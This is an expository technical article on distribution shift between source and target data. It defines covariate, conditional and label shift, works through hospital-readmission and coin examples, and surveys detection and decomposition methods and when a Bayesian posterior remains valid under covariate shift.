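# Covariate and Conditional Shift Between Pretraining and Downstream Tasks: When a Model or Posterior Learned on Source Data Transfers

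## Source, target and posterior: the terms and the two kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a statistical model learns from and the data people later apply it to. The distribution behind the training data is the source, and the distribution behind the later data is the target. Much of modern machine learning accepts this mismatch by design. A developer pretrains a large model on broad, plentiful data, and someone else adapts it to a narrower task with far fewer examples, so the source and target are also called "pretraining" and "downstream". Whether the model still works on the target depends on what has changed between the two distributions and on what the user carries over. The user may carry over one fitted model or, in Bayesian statistics, a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the model's possible parameter values, given the data.

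In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on data from an academic hospital to predict unplanned readmission and ran it on patients at a safety-net hospital, which treats people regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's data. The hospitals differed both in their mix of patients and in the relationship between a patient's record and the chance of readmission. The researchers linked both differences to the same input, the number of emergency department visits, and found that each hospital's data had produced that number by a different procedure. After they corrected it, the difference in patient mix no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any subgroup.

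### Which part of the distribution moves

The inputs are x and the output is y. Any joint distribution over them factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) describes how often each input occurs and p(y|x) is the distribution of the output given the input. For the readmission model, p(x) is the patient mix and p(y|x) is the chance that a patient with a given record is readmitted.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of the covariates, or inputs, while p(y|x) stays the same. Conditional shift is a change in p(y|x), whether or not p(x) also changes. The joint distribution can also be factored as p(y) p(x|y). Label shift is a change in p(y), the frequencies of the outputs, while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each output, stays the same.

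Label shift changes p(y) while p(x|y) stays fixed, and it normally changes p(y|x) too. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease and still running in January, when it flags 5%. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray at both times, so p(x|y) has not changed. Now suppose the only input were a cough, and that 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of everyone else had one (these figures are invented). At a prevalence of 0.1%, a coughing patient has pneumonia with probability 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0999), about 0.8%. At 5%, the probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), about 30%. A guarantee that assumes a fixed p(y|x) therefore does not normally cover label shift.

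Amos Storkey drew up a longer list in the opening chapter of a 2009 book that Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues edited, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. It has six entries:

- simple covariate shift, as above;
- prior probability shift, which is another name for label shift;
- sample selection bias, where some hidden process decides which examples reach the training set;
- imbalanced data, where the modeller deliberately discards examples of a common class;
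- domain shift, where the way of measuring changes;
- source component shift, where the data come from several sub-populations whose proportions change.

The emergency-visits column at the two hospitals is a domain shift in Storkey's sense. Only the first two entries name a factor of the distribution. The rest describe how a shift comes about, and any of them could change p(x), p(y|x) or both. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) make this distinction in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, where they treat selection bias as a cause of shift, not a kind of shift.

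Moreno-Torres and colleagues gave a few lines to shifts in which both factors change, on the grounds that these were rarer than the others and too hard to solve. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, judge such joint shifts to be more common than not in medicine, though they give no count. The readmission model fits their view, as does a second case from Singh and colleagues, in which both factors changed and a model of public insurance coverage lost 13.7% of its accuracy between Nebraska and Louisiana. Pure covariate shift is probably best seen as an assumption that makes the mathematics tractable, which a user then has to defend for the data at hand.

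Papers use these terms inconsistently. One definition of covariate shift that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected has p(y|x) changing, the reverse of the usual meaning. "Concept shift" is a common synonym for conditional shift, but both they and Butler and colleagues reserve it for cases where the other factor of the joint distribution stays fixed. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses "conditional shift" for a change in p(x|y) rather than p(y|x).

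In *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, Cai and Wei (2019) use "posterior drift" for the case where p(x) is the same in source and target but p(y|x) differs. They call p(y|x) a posterior because a classifier treats y as an unknown and x as evidence about it. Their example is crowdsourcing, where many casual workers and a few experts label the same sort of images with different accuracy. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) uses the same term when the outputs are numbers instead of classes. The definition involves no distribution over weights, so a theorem about posterior drift concerns conditional shift and does not establish whether a Bayesian posterior over the parameters has moved.

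### How wrong the model is in source and target

Two hypothetical hospitals can illustrate the remaining quantities. Suppose that in both hospitals 10% of patients under 65 come back, as do 20% of patients aged 65 or over. Older patients make up a fifth of the source hospital's patients and three fifths of the target's. Only the age mix differs, so this is covariate shift. Now suppose a model ignores age and predicts the source average, 12%, for every patient.

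| | Source share | Target share | Density ratio | True rate | Model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.0020 |
| 65 and over | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.0259 |

The density ratio at a point is the target density divided by the source density. In this example, it is an input type's share of the target divided by its share of the source, so it measures how over- or under-represented that type is in the target relative to the source. Its largest value, M, is 3 here. Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, define M with the joint densities of x and y. Under covariate shift, the p(y|x) factors cancel, and their M becomes the largest ratio of the input densities.

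The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a predicted distribution p lies from the true one r:

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) log [ r(y) / p(y) ], summed over the possible outputs y.

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and it is large when p gives little probability to something that happens often. With natural logarithms, the older patients in the table contribute 0.2 log(0.20/0.12) + 0.8 log(0.80/0.88), which is 0.0259.

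The source loss K⁰ is the average of this divergence over the source inputs, and the target loss K¹ is its average over the target inputs. Each loss compares the model with the true p(y|x) of its own distribution, which matters when p(y|x) differs between source and target. In the example, K⁰ = 0.8 × 0.0020 + 0.2 × 0.0259, about 0.0068, while K¹ = 0.4 × 0.0020 + 0.6 × 0.0259, about 0.0163. The model and the true rates are the same in both, but the target loss is about 2.4 times the source loss because the patients the model predicts badly are more common in the target.

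Someone who has outcomes only from the source can still recover K¹ by importance weighting, which multiplies each source example's loss by the density ratio. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.0020 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.0259 = 0.0163, the same as before. The method goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, from 2000. It works only if p(y|x) is the same in the source and the target. Butler and colleagues illustrate the failure with a fictional sepsis model that stays inaccurate at a second hospital even after its users reweight the data, because the two hospitals' monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient. Calibrating the instruments would fix the problem.

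Another defect of the crude model is that its single rate cannot reproduce both 10% and 20%. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true p(y|x), and well-specified when some setting does. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe a misspecified model as too simple to express the target function; in Bayesian terms, the truth lies outside the prior. The best single rate is 12% for the source hospital and 16% for the target hospital, so the best model depends on the mix of patients. A model with a separate rate for each age group is well-specified, and its best setting is 10% and 20% in either hospital. This is the basis for the claim that Bayesian prediction may ignore covariate shift.

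### The posterior and three ways of carrying it over

So far the model has been a single set of parameters w, which for a neural network are its weights. A Bayesian starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over parameter settings that expresses what seems plausible before any data. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a setting w gives to the observed data D. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / Z, with Z = ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw.

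The left-hand side is the posterior. The normalising constant Z is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior, and its negative logarithm, F = −log Z, is the free energy. To predict, a Bayesian averages the model's predictions over the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive (the procedure is also called Bayesian model averaging):

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw.

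Two coin tosses illustrate all of these terms. Let w be the chance of heads, with a flat prior between 0 and 1. If both tosses come up heads, the likelihood is w², Z is 1/3 and the posterior density is 3w². The best-fitting single setting, w = 1, makes a third head certain. The posterior predictive probability of a third head is only 3/4, because it averages over all values of w, including those below 1 that could have produced two heads by chance.

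If the tosses instead give a head and then a tail, the likelihood is w(1 − w), Z is 1/6 and the free energy is log 6, about 1.79. A model that fixes the coin as fair gives the same data probability 1/4, for a free energy of log 4, about 1.39. This lower free energy is better, even though the flexible model contains the fair coin and can fit exactly as well. The flexible model has a higher free energy because it also puts prior probability on lopsided coins that fit badly. Statisticians describe this as free energy trading fit against complexity.

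Transferring a learned posterior can mean any of three practices. The most direct is to compute the posterior predictive from source data and use it unchanged on target inputs. This practice does not update the posterior on target data, so it cannot correct for a change in p(y|x).

Another practice is to pick one model and discard the rest. Munn and Wei do this with checkpoints, the sets of weights saved during pretraining. They compute a free energy for the neighbourhood of each checkpoint, choose the checkpoint with the lowest, and fine-tune it in the ordinary way. They use Bayesian methods only to rank the checkpoints, and the predictions come from the fine-tuned network.

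Finally, the source posterior can replace p(w) as the prior in Bayes' rule for the target task. Target data can then move the distribution towards the new truth, at a rate that depends on how sharply the source data had concentrated it. A result proved for one of these practices need not hold for the others. For instance, a good rule for choosing checkpoints does not guarantee that averaged predictions will be accurate on new inputs.

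### Two examples to carry forward

In one example, only the input distribution changes. Source inputs follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, target inputs follow one with mean 1 and variance 1, and p(y|x) is the same in both. About 95% of source inputs fall between −4 and 4, and about 95% of target inputs fall between −1 and 3, so the source data cover the target range well. The ratio of target to source density is also finite everywhere. Transfer would be much less reliable if the roles were swapped, because the model would be trained on the narrow distribution and used on the wide one.

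In the other example, only p(y|x) changes. A coin lands heads with probability 0.5 in the source and 0.8 in the target. There is no input, or equivalently x has the same value on every toss, so p(x) cannot shift and the density ratio of the inputs is exactly 1. (With a constant input, p(y|x) equals p(y), so the example also meets the definition of label shift.) A model whose one free parameter is the chance of heads is well-specified in both the source and the target because it can represent both probabilities, so misspecification cannot explain any failure of transfer here. The shift also cannot be detected from target inputs without their outcomes, since they look exactly like source inputs.

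## Finding out which part of the distribution has changed

Someone about to use a model on a new target usually has labeled source data but only unlabeled inputs from the target. Labels take time or money to get; a hospital, for example, has to wait to learn whether a patient comes back. It makes sense to compare the source and target inputs before collecting any target labels.

### Comparing the inputs

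A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. A simple version computes the difference between the average source input and the average target input, then shuffles the "source" and "target" labels many times and recomputes the difference after each shuffle. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the inputs have probably shifted. This test can't reliably detect a shift that changes the variance but not the mean, however much data the analyst collects.

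A classifier gives a more general test. The analyst pools the inputs, trains a model to predict from x alone whether a point came from the source or the target, and scores it on held-out points. With equal numbers of each and no shift in the inputs, it can beat 50% only by luck. For the Gaussian pair (source mean 0 and variance 4, target mean 1 and variance 1), the best possible classifier labels inputs between about −0.18 and 2.85 as target and the rest as source, and is right about 70% of the time. On 100 held-out points, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a score of 70% is four standard deviations above chance.

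The same classifier yields the density ratio. Write p₀(x) and p₁(x) for the source and target input densities, α for the fraction of pooled points that come from the target, and π(x) for the probability that a pooled point with input x is a target point. Bayes' rule gives

π(x) = α p₁(x) / [α p₁(x) + (1 − α) p₀(x)],

and rearranging it gives

p₁(x) / p₀(x) = [(1 − α)/α] × π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

Suppose the pool holds 9,000 source points and 1,000 target points from the Gaussian pair. At x = 4/3, a perfect classifier assigns probability 0.208 to the target. Multiplying the odds, 0.208/0.792, by 9 to correct for the imbalance gives a target-to-source density ratio of 2.36. Inputs near 4/3 are therefore more than twice as common in the target distribution as in the source, even though most pooled points there come from the source.

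The classifier must be flexible enough to fit the true log-odds. With equal numbers of samples from each distribution, these are 0.19 + x − 0.375x² in this example. A logistic regression on x alone would miss the quadratic term, so its estimated ratio would keep growing as x increases, while the true ratio falls towards zero. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, build their method on such a classifier and recommend fitting it slightly more closely to the data than is best for its accuracy. Errors in the ratio matter more when it is used to weight a loss.

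A positive result does not show that the model will perform worse. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, and the input that shifted may be one the model hardly uses. The inputs the classifier relies on can indicate what changed. When Cai and colleagues gave their classifier a training set of only people aged 25 or under and a target set of all ages, age was the most important feature.

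### Why the inputs cannot settle the matter

No comparison of inputs can rule out a conditional shift. The proof needs two imaginary worlds. In both, the source data come from p₀(x) p₀(y|x) and the target inputs from p₁(x). In world A the target outcomes also follow p₀(y|x), so the shift is purely covariate. In world B they follow some other rule r(y|x), which can be anything. An analyst with n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target inputs has data whose probability density is

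∏ᵢ p₀(xᵢ) p₀(yᵢ|xᵢ) × ∏ⱼ p₁(xⱼ)

in either world, because r appears nowhere in it. Any procedure for detecting conditional shift is a function of those data, perhaps with some added randomness, so it raises the alarm equally often in A and in B. If it gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time in A, it detects the shift at most 5% of the time in B. Increasing n and m does not help.

Estimates of accuracy fail for the same reason. If the outcome is yes/no and world B reverses every label, a classifier that errs on 10% of target cases in A errs on 90% in B. Any single estimate of its error is therefore off by at least 40 points in one of the two worlds.

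*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) starts from a standard learning-theory bound on the target error. The bound depends on the source error, the discrepancy between the input distributions, and how well a single classifier can fit both the source and target labels. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the discrepancy, but estimating the last term generally requires target labels. Reweighting the source to reduce the discrepancy can therefore increase the last term without the analyst noticing.

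Getting around the proof requires an assumption that excludes world B. Assuming covariate shift excludes it directly. Assuming label shift also excludes it, because we can then use a change in the inputs to infer how the outcome frequencies changed. Neither assumption can be fully checked without target outcomes.

### Collecting labels and splitting the drop

A small number of labels can be enough to detect a large shift. For the coin that lands heads half the time in the source and 80% of the time in the target, 20 target tosses are a reasonable test. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads about 2% of the time, and the target coin does so about 80% of the time.

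Real problems have inputs, and there the analyst has to compare p(y|x) at the same x, because a change in the mix of patients can raise the overall readmission rate by itself. Cai and colleagues deal with this by comparing performance on a "shared distribution" of inputs, which puts most weight where source and target are both dense:

s(x) ∝ p₀(x) p₁(x) / [p₀(x) + p₁(x)].

Their method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), then moves from source to target in three steps. It changes the inputs from the source mix to the shared mix, swaps the source p(y|x) for the target p(y|x) on the shared mix, and changes the inputs from the shared mix to the target mix. The changes in loss from these steps add up to the total drop in performance.

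We can work through the arithmetic with the two hospitals from the previous section, except that the target hospital now readmits 30% of its older patients instead of 20%. The model predicts that nobody will be readmitted, so its error rate in each group is that group's readmission rate.

| | Source share | Shared share | Target share | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
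| Under 65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 65 and over | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The source error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 12%. On the shared mix, the error is 13.6% with source outcomes and 17.2% with target outcomes. On the target mix, it is 22%. The 10-point increase in error therefore consists of 1.6 points from common inputs that are harder, 3.6 points from the changed p(y|x), and 4.8 points from inputs that were rarer in the source.

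These shares depend on which patient mix the analyst uses for the comparison. The conditional part is 3.6 points on the shared mix, but it would be 2 points on the source mix and 6 on the target mix, because the conditional distribution changed only for older patients, whose share differs across the mixes. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions are not very sensitive to which formula defines the shared distribution, and another formula they list, the smaller of the two densities, gives 3.3 points here. This suggests that the choice of formula matters little, but the figure of 36% for the conditional share of the drop still applies only to the chosen reference population.

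No samples from the shared distribution are available, so the method reweights the source and target samples. A source example's weight is proportional to p₁/(p₀ + p₁), which is the domain classifier's output when the pool is balanced. A target example's weight is proportional to p₀/(p₀ + p₁). Examples that the classifier confidently assigns to their own domain therefore count for little in the comparison.

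Cai and colleagues tried this on two tasks, predicting whether a person has a job from census data and classifying land use from satellite images. They created the shift themselves in three of the cases below, so they knew which part of the distribution had changed. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Case | Harder common inputs | Changed p(y\|x) | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
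| West Virginia to Maryland, education withheld | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Trained only on ages up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Trained with ages up to 25 over-represented | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, source and target features aligned | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The standard errors in the census rows are about one point or less, so the 6.29 is well above zero. Each column suggests a different remedy. If the common inputs are harder, reweighting the source data may be enough. If the loss is on inputs that the source lacked, the modeller needs examples of them. If p(y|x) has changed, the modeller can collect new target labels or add input variables that make the relation stable again. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the decomposition to consumer panels simulated by language models, and warns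 that reweighting a panel to match the target's demographics will not help when the conditional term dominates.

The remedies improved accuracy in all three census cases. Adding education to the West Virginia model raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, and widening the age range of the training data in the second case raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the third, reweighting raised it from 69% to 80%, although the largest term was the one whose remedy is collecting new data. Cai and colleagues concede that the line between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it seems safer to try reweighting, which takes little effort, whenever the sum of those terms exceeds the conditional term.

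The last row comes from a method that trains a network to produce internal features on which source and target look alike. As intended, the loss from shifted inputs almost disappeared. But the model lost 5.29 points to conditional shift instead, and it did no better on the target than a model trained the ordinary way. Whether a shift counts as covariate or conditional therefore depends on what is used as x, and changing the representation can turn one into the other.

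DISDE compares only two distributions at a time, handles only losses that are averages over examples, and is invalid if source and target share no inputs. Averages can also hide changes that offset each other. Singh and colleagues therefore added a step that looks for subgroups with a large loss. Before seeing the results, the user must set the smallest subgroup size and the smallest performance drop worth finding.

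When source and target don't overlap, conditional shift is hard to define as well as to estimate. If no source patient is over 90, the source data don't determine p(y|x) for 95-year-olds. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of conditional shift then takes arbitrary values. They propose pairing each source input with nearby target inputs, using optimal transport (the way to move one distribution onto the other with the least total movement), and comparing outcomes within the pairs. This measure is defined even without overlap, but it can be above zero when p(y|x) has not changed, because the paired inputs differ. For example, if y equals x exactly in both halves of the Gaussian pair, the measure without their smoothing term is 1.17, the average distance between paired inputs. It is therefore better used as a component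 of an error bound than as a test of whether p(y|x) changed.

The loss can also stay the same despite a large conditional shift. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has an average log loss of log 2, about 0.69, on both the source coin and the target coin, so there is no drop in performance to split between covariate and conditional shift. But the model's KL divergence from the true distribution rises from 0 to 0.19, because the target coin is more predictable and the model doesn't use that predictability. This increase shows up in the target loss K¹ but not in the raw log loss, so an analyst who has target labels should also check whether a model refitted on them does better.

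### What real datasets show

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied DISDE to five tabular datasets covering US census records, traffic accidents and taxi trips. They trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations. Most of the shifts were between places, such as California and Puerto Rico. Among 169 source–target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the change in p(y|x) accounted for most of the fall in 80% of pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 87.2% according to its analysis.

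The conditional share varied a good deal between settings. It was 100% for taxi data moved from New York to Bogotá, 89% for income prediction from California to Puerto Rico, and 62% for public health insurance from Nebraska to Louisiana. For the same insurance task moved from 2010 to 2017, it was 13%. Liu and colleagues had to create an almost wholly covariate shift by over-sampling young Californians in the source and older ones in the target.

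The headline share counts only pairs with large performance drops in tabular data, so it doesn't measure how common conditional shift is in general. By contrast, in older benchmarks that compare demographic groups, such as white men and non-white women, a model trained on one group did nearly as well on the other as the best model for that group. Liu and colleagues also expect conditional shift to be rarer in images and text, where the input contains most of what a person needs to assign the label. They didn't measure this, but the satellite row in the table above is consistent with it, with a conditional term of practically zero under ordinary training.

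Choosing a model on source data alone relies on the correlation between source and target accuracy, which also varies with the kind of shift. Across configurations, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy in the artificial age shift, 19% from California to Puerto Rico, and 4% for accident data from California to Oregon.

Later work on the same kind of data found a similar pattern, though the evidence is more limited. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared XGBoost, a standard method built on decision trees, with TabPFN v2, a network pretrained to make predictions on small tables. Across nine datasets, both were less accurate under conditional shift than under covariate shift. XGBoost was the more accurate of the two under both kinds of shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. The two kinds of shift were tested on different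 datasets, so some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the kind of shift.

Liu and colleagues then looked for where in the input space the relation between inputs and income had changed. They fitted one income model to Californian data and another to Puerto Rican data, both weighted towards shared inputs, and trained a shallow decision tree to predict where the two disagreed. The tree picked out college-educated people in business and educational jobs. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk on this work, suggests language as the cause, since these jobs depend on it and the official languages differ. Adding language variables to the Californian model improved its predictions in Puerto Rico.

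### When a hidden cause moves both factors

A model of y given x leaves out other causes of y. If the distribution of one of them changes, p(y|x) changes too, even though the mechanism that produces y from all its causes stays the same. Storkey made this point in his 2009 chapter on dataset shift, and education in Maryland and language in Puerto Rico are examples of it.

Suppose that at both the source and target hospitals, 30% of patients who live alone are readmitted, compared with 10% of other patients. Living alone also leads to more emergency visits, so 60% of patients who live alone have many visits, compared with 20% of the others. The hospitals record visits but not living arrangements. At the source hospital 20% of patients live alone, and at the target 60% do.

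| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with many visits | 28% | 44% |
| Readmitted, many visits | 19% | 26% |
| Readmitted, few visits | 12% | 19% |

Both the input distribution and p(y|x) have changed, although the hospitals differ only in how many patients live alone. If the hospitals recorded whether each patient lives alone, the shift would be purely covariate. If they differed instead in a hidden cause that affected readmission but not visits, the input test would miss the shift, because p(y|x) would change while the distribution of visits stayed the same.

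Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that several parts of the distribution normally change together. When the distribution of a confounder, a hidden variable that causes both x and y, shifts, p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all shift at once. The distribution of x and y given the confounder stays the same, but the confounder is unobserved. On this view, methods that assume only covariate shift or only label shift make an assumption that seldom holds.

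Their evidence comes from eight tabular datasets, including hospital readmission, income and food stamps. For each they estimated the mutual information between the environment (the state, say) and the inputs or outcomes, a quantity that is zero when the two are unrelated. All the kinds of shift came out above zero in all eight datasets. The sizes they give for conditional shift cannot be right, however. Seven of the eight lie between 1.88 and 2.13, while a yes/no outcome carries at most one bit of information. Mutual information also obeys an identity:

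conditional shift = label shift + shift in p(x|y) − covariate shift.

For readmission, the paper's other three figures give 0.068 + 0.107 − 0.097 = 0.078, but it reports 2.032. When recomputed this way, conditional shift remains positive in every dataset but exceeds covariate shift in only three (public insurance coverage, diabetes and hypertension). These values still support the claim that the two shifts occur together, but not the impression that conditional shift is many times larger.

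Reddy and colleagues did not observe a confounder but infer one because the shifts occur together. A real change of mechanism alongside a change of population would produce the same pattern. In their food stamps example, states have different eligibility rules, which could be called either a hidden variable or a different mechanism. In both cases, the practical advice is to record more variables that carry information about whatever differs. XGBoost's average accuracy on the new environments was 69.9% with only clearly causal inputs and 77.0% with all available inputs.

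If the same hidden causes change both p(x) and p(y|x), the observed shift in the inputs might indicate how large the unobserved shift in p(y|x) is. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, looked for such a link in two projects where many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites. They used each site's data to build an interval that should contain the result at another site. Intervals that adjusted only for age, gender, education and similar variables missed too often. But on a common standardised scale, the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift. Intervals that assumed it was no larger covered the new results reliably and were much narrower than worst-case intervals.

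This does not contradict the two-worlds proof, because the regularity is empirical and the researchers could find it only because they had outcomes at every site. It also conflicts less with the census results than it first seems, because Liu and colleagues measured lost accuracy and counted only large losses, while Jin and colleagues measured standardised differences between laboratories that were all trying to follow one protocol. Jin and colleagues confine the finding to settings of that kind, where many small accidents separate the sites. They say it may fail when, for example, one study uses university students and another recruits only middle-aged people.

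## When a source posterior stays valid under covariate shift

Suppose an analyst has made these checks and is willing to assume that only the distribution of inputs differs between source and target. Under Bayes' rule, the source posterior then needs no adjustment, and if the model is well specified, no adjustment would improve predictions much. But if the model is misspecified, the unadjusted posterior can predict badly in the target, and more source data won't fix it.

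### Why the input density cancels

Let the model of the outputs have parameters w, and let a separate model of the inputs have parameters φ. The likelihood of the source examples is

p(D|w, φ) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w) × ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ|φ).

If the prior treats w and φ as independent, integrating over φ turns the input factors into a single number, C = ∫ p(φ) ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ|φ) dφ, and the posterior for w is

p(w|D) = C p(w) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w) / ∫ C p(w′) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w′) dw′.

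C does not depend on w, so it comes out of the integral and cancels. Unlabelled target inputs would only add factors to C, and those would cancel too. The posterior would therefore be the same even if we knew the target's input density exactly.

Suppose a model has a separate readmission rate for each age group, and in a source sample of 100 patients, 8 of the 80 younger patients and 4 of the 20 older ones were readmitted. With a flat prior on each rate, the posterior for younger patients has mean 11.0% and standard deviation 3.4 points. For older patients, the mean is 22.7% and the standard deviation is 8.7 points. Older patients make up three fifths of the target hospital's intake, compared with one fifth of the source sample. This difference gives no new information about either rate, but it means the less certain estimate is used more often.

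The cancellation requires that no parameter enters both p(y|x) and p(x), and that the prior does not link w and φ. Lars Kai Hansen worked out this condition in a chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. When it holds, unlabelled inputs carry no information about p(y|x). A classifier that models sick and healthy patients as two Gaussians does not meet it, because the centres of the Gaussians determine both where inputs fall and which class a given input probably belongs to. Its posterior should therefore use every unlabelled input, including the one awaiting a prediction.

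Storkey's chapter in the same book illustrates the cancellation with lung cancer. A public smoking ban may change how much people smoke, but (leaving passive smoking aside) the risk for a person with given habits stays the same. Storkey also extended the argument to Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Suppose someone adds an input x* whose outcome y* nobody knows. The prediction at another input x becomes

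∫ p(y, y*|x, x*, D) dy* = p(y|x, D),

because the joint distribution for two points has to agree with the distribution for one of them alone. This property is Kolmogorov consistency, and it means that inputs without outcomes have no effect on predictions.

Proper probability models of p(y|x) are unaffected by the input distribution, but not every method that predicts y from x is. The objective of the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin between two classes, is not a normalised probability. Normalising it requires a correction factor for every input, and that factor depends on the weights, so adding an unlabelled input changes the objective.

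Storkey concluded that reweighting source data towards the target brings a computational gain rather than a modelling one. A straight line fitted to curved data with weights that favour the target region fits well there and badly elsewhere. In Storkey's view, the modeller has in effect replaced a global line with a local one. A model built from many local lines would fit everywhere without weights, but it would require computing lines that no target input uses. In a Gaussian process, giving a source example less weight only discards information and widens the posterior.

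### How much target loss remains

We cannot tell from the cancellation how accurate the predictions will be. Feng and Tian (2024) prove in *Lecture 3* that a well-specified model has the same best parameters in source and target. Let w* be the true parameters. At any input x, the expected log loss of other parameters w exceeds that of w* by the KL divergence between their predictions, which is never negative. The gap stays non-negative when averaged over any distribution of inputs, so w* minimises both the source and target loss.

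The remaining error comes from having finite data. Write I_S for the Fisher information under the source, which is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the log loss at w* over source inputs. I_T is the same average over target inputs. High curvature means that a small error in w raises the loss a lot, so the data determine w precisely. After n source examples the error e in the estimate has a covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n. In the target that error costs about ½ eᵀ I_T e. Averaging the cost over the possible errors gives

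K¹ ≈ Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / (2n),

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With no shift, the trace equals d, the number of parameters. It rises when the target loss is sensitive to combinations of parameters that the source data estimated poorly.

For the hospital model with two separate rates, the trace is the sum of the two density ratios, 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, compared with 2 under no shift. With 1,000 source patients, K¹ is about 0.0018. The crude model that predicts 12% for everyone has a K¹ of 0.0163, and more source data does not lower it.

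Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, turned this approximation into a guarantee. They studied maximum likelihood, which picks the single setting that gives the observed source outputs the highest probability. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, its target loss exceeds the best possible by at most

c × Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n,

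where c is a fixed constant. They also proved a lower bound. Whatever method an analyst uses, there is a true parameter setting for which the expected excess loss is at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). Both input distributions stay fixed in this comparison, so the bound applies even to a method that knows the density ratio exactly. Shimodaira's earlier proof, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, held only in the limit of large samples and compared unweighted maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself. The factor of 50 does leave room for a method that needs several times less data at moderate n.

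The upper bound rests on these assumptions:

- the model is well-specified, and p(y|x) is the same in source and target;
- random fluctuations in the slope and curvature of the source loss shrink at the usual rate as n grows;
- the third derivatives of the loss have a finite upper limit;
- the source loss has a single minimum;
- n exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem.

The lower bound also requires a convex target loss and Fisher information matrices that are invertible and vary smoothly. Neither bound requires the largest density ratio to be finite. Ge and colleagues relaxed the single-minimum condition in one case, phase retrieval, where the output depends on the square of a linear function, so w and −w fit equally well.

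In linear regression with 100 inputs, each with variance 1, moving the target mean a distance of 10 from the source mean doubles the trace from 100 to 200, but raises the theorem's threshold, up to a constant, from 400 examples to about 265,000. For Gaussian inputs, the average excess loss is exactly Tr/(2(n − d − 1)) when n > d + 1, which gives 0.11 with 1,000 examples. So in this case the high threshold probably reflects the method of proof more than any real failure of the estimate.

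Bayesian prediction has the same leading term. Yano and Komaki (2014), in *Asymptotically Constant-Risk Predictive Densities*, considered data and target variables that follow different distributions but share an unknown parameter. For a prior that does not change with n, the KL loss of the posterior predictive is the trace divided by 2n, plus smaller terms. Using another such prior, or plugging in a single estimate instead of averaging over the posterior, changes only those smaller terms.

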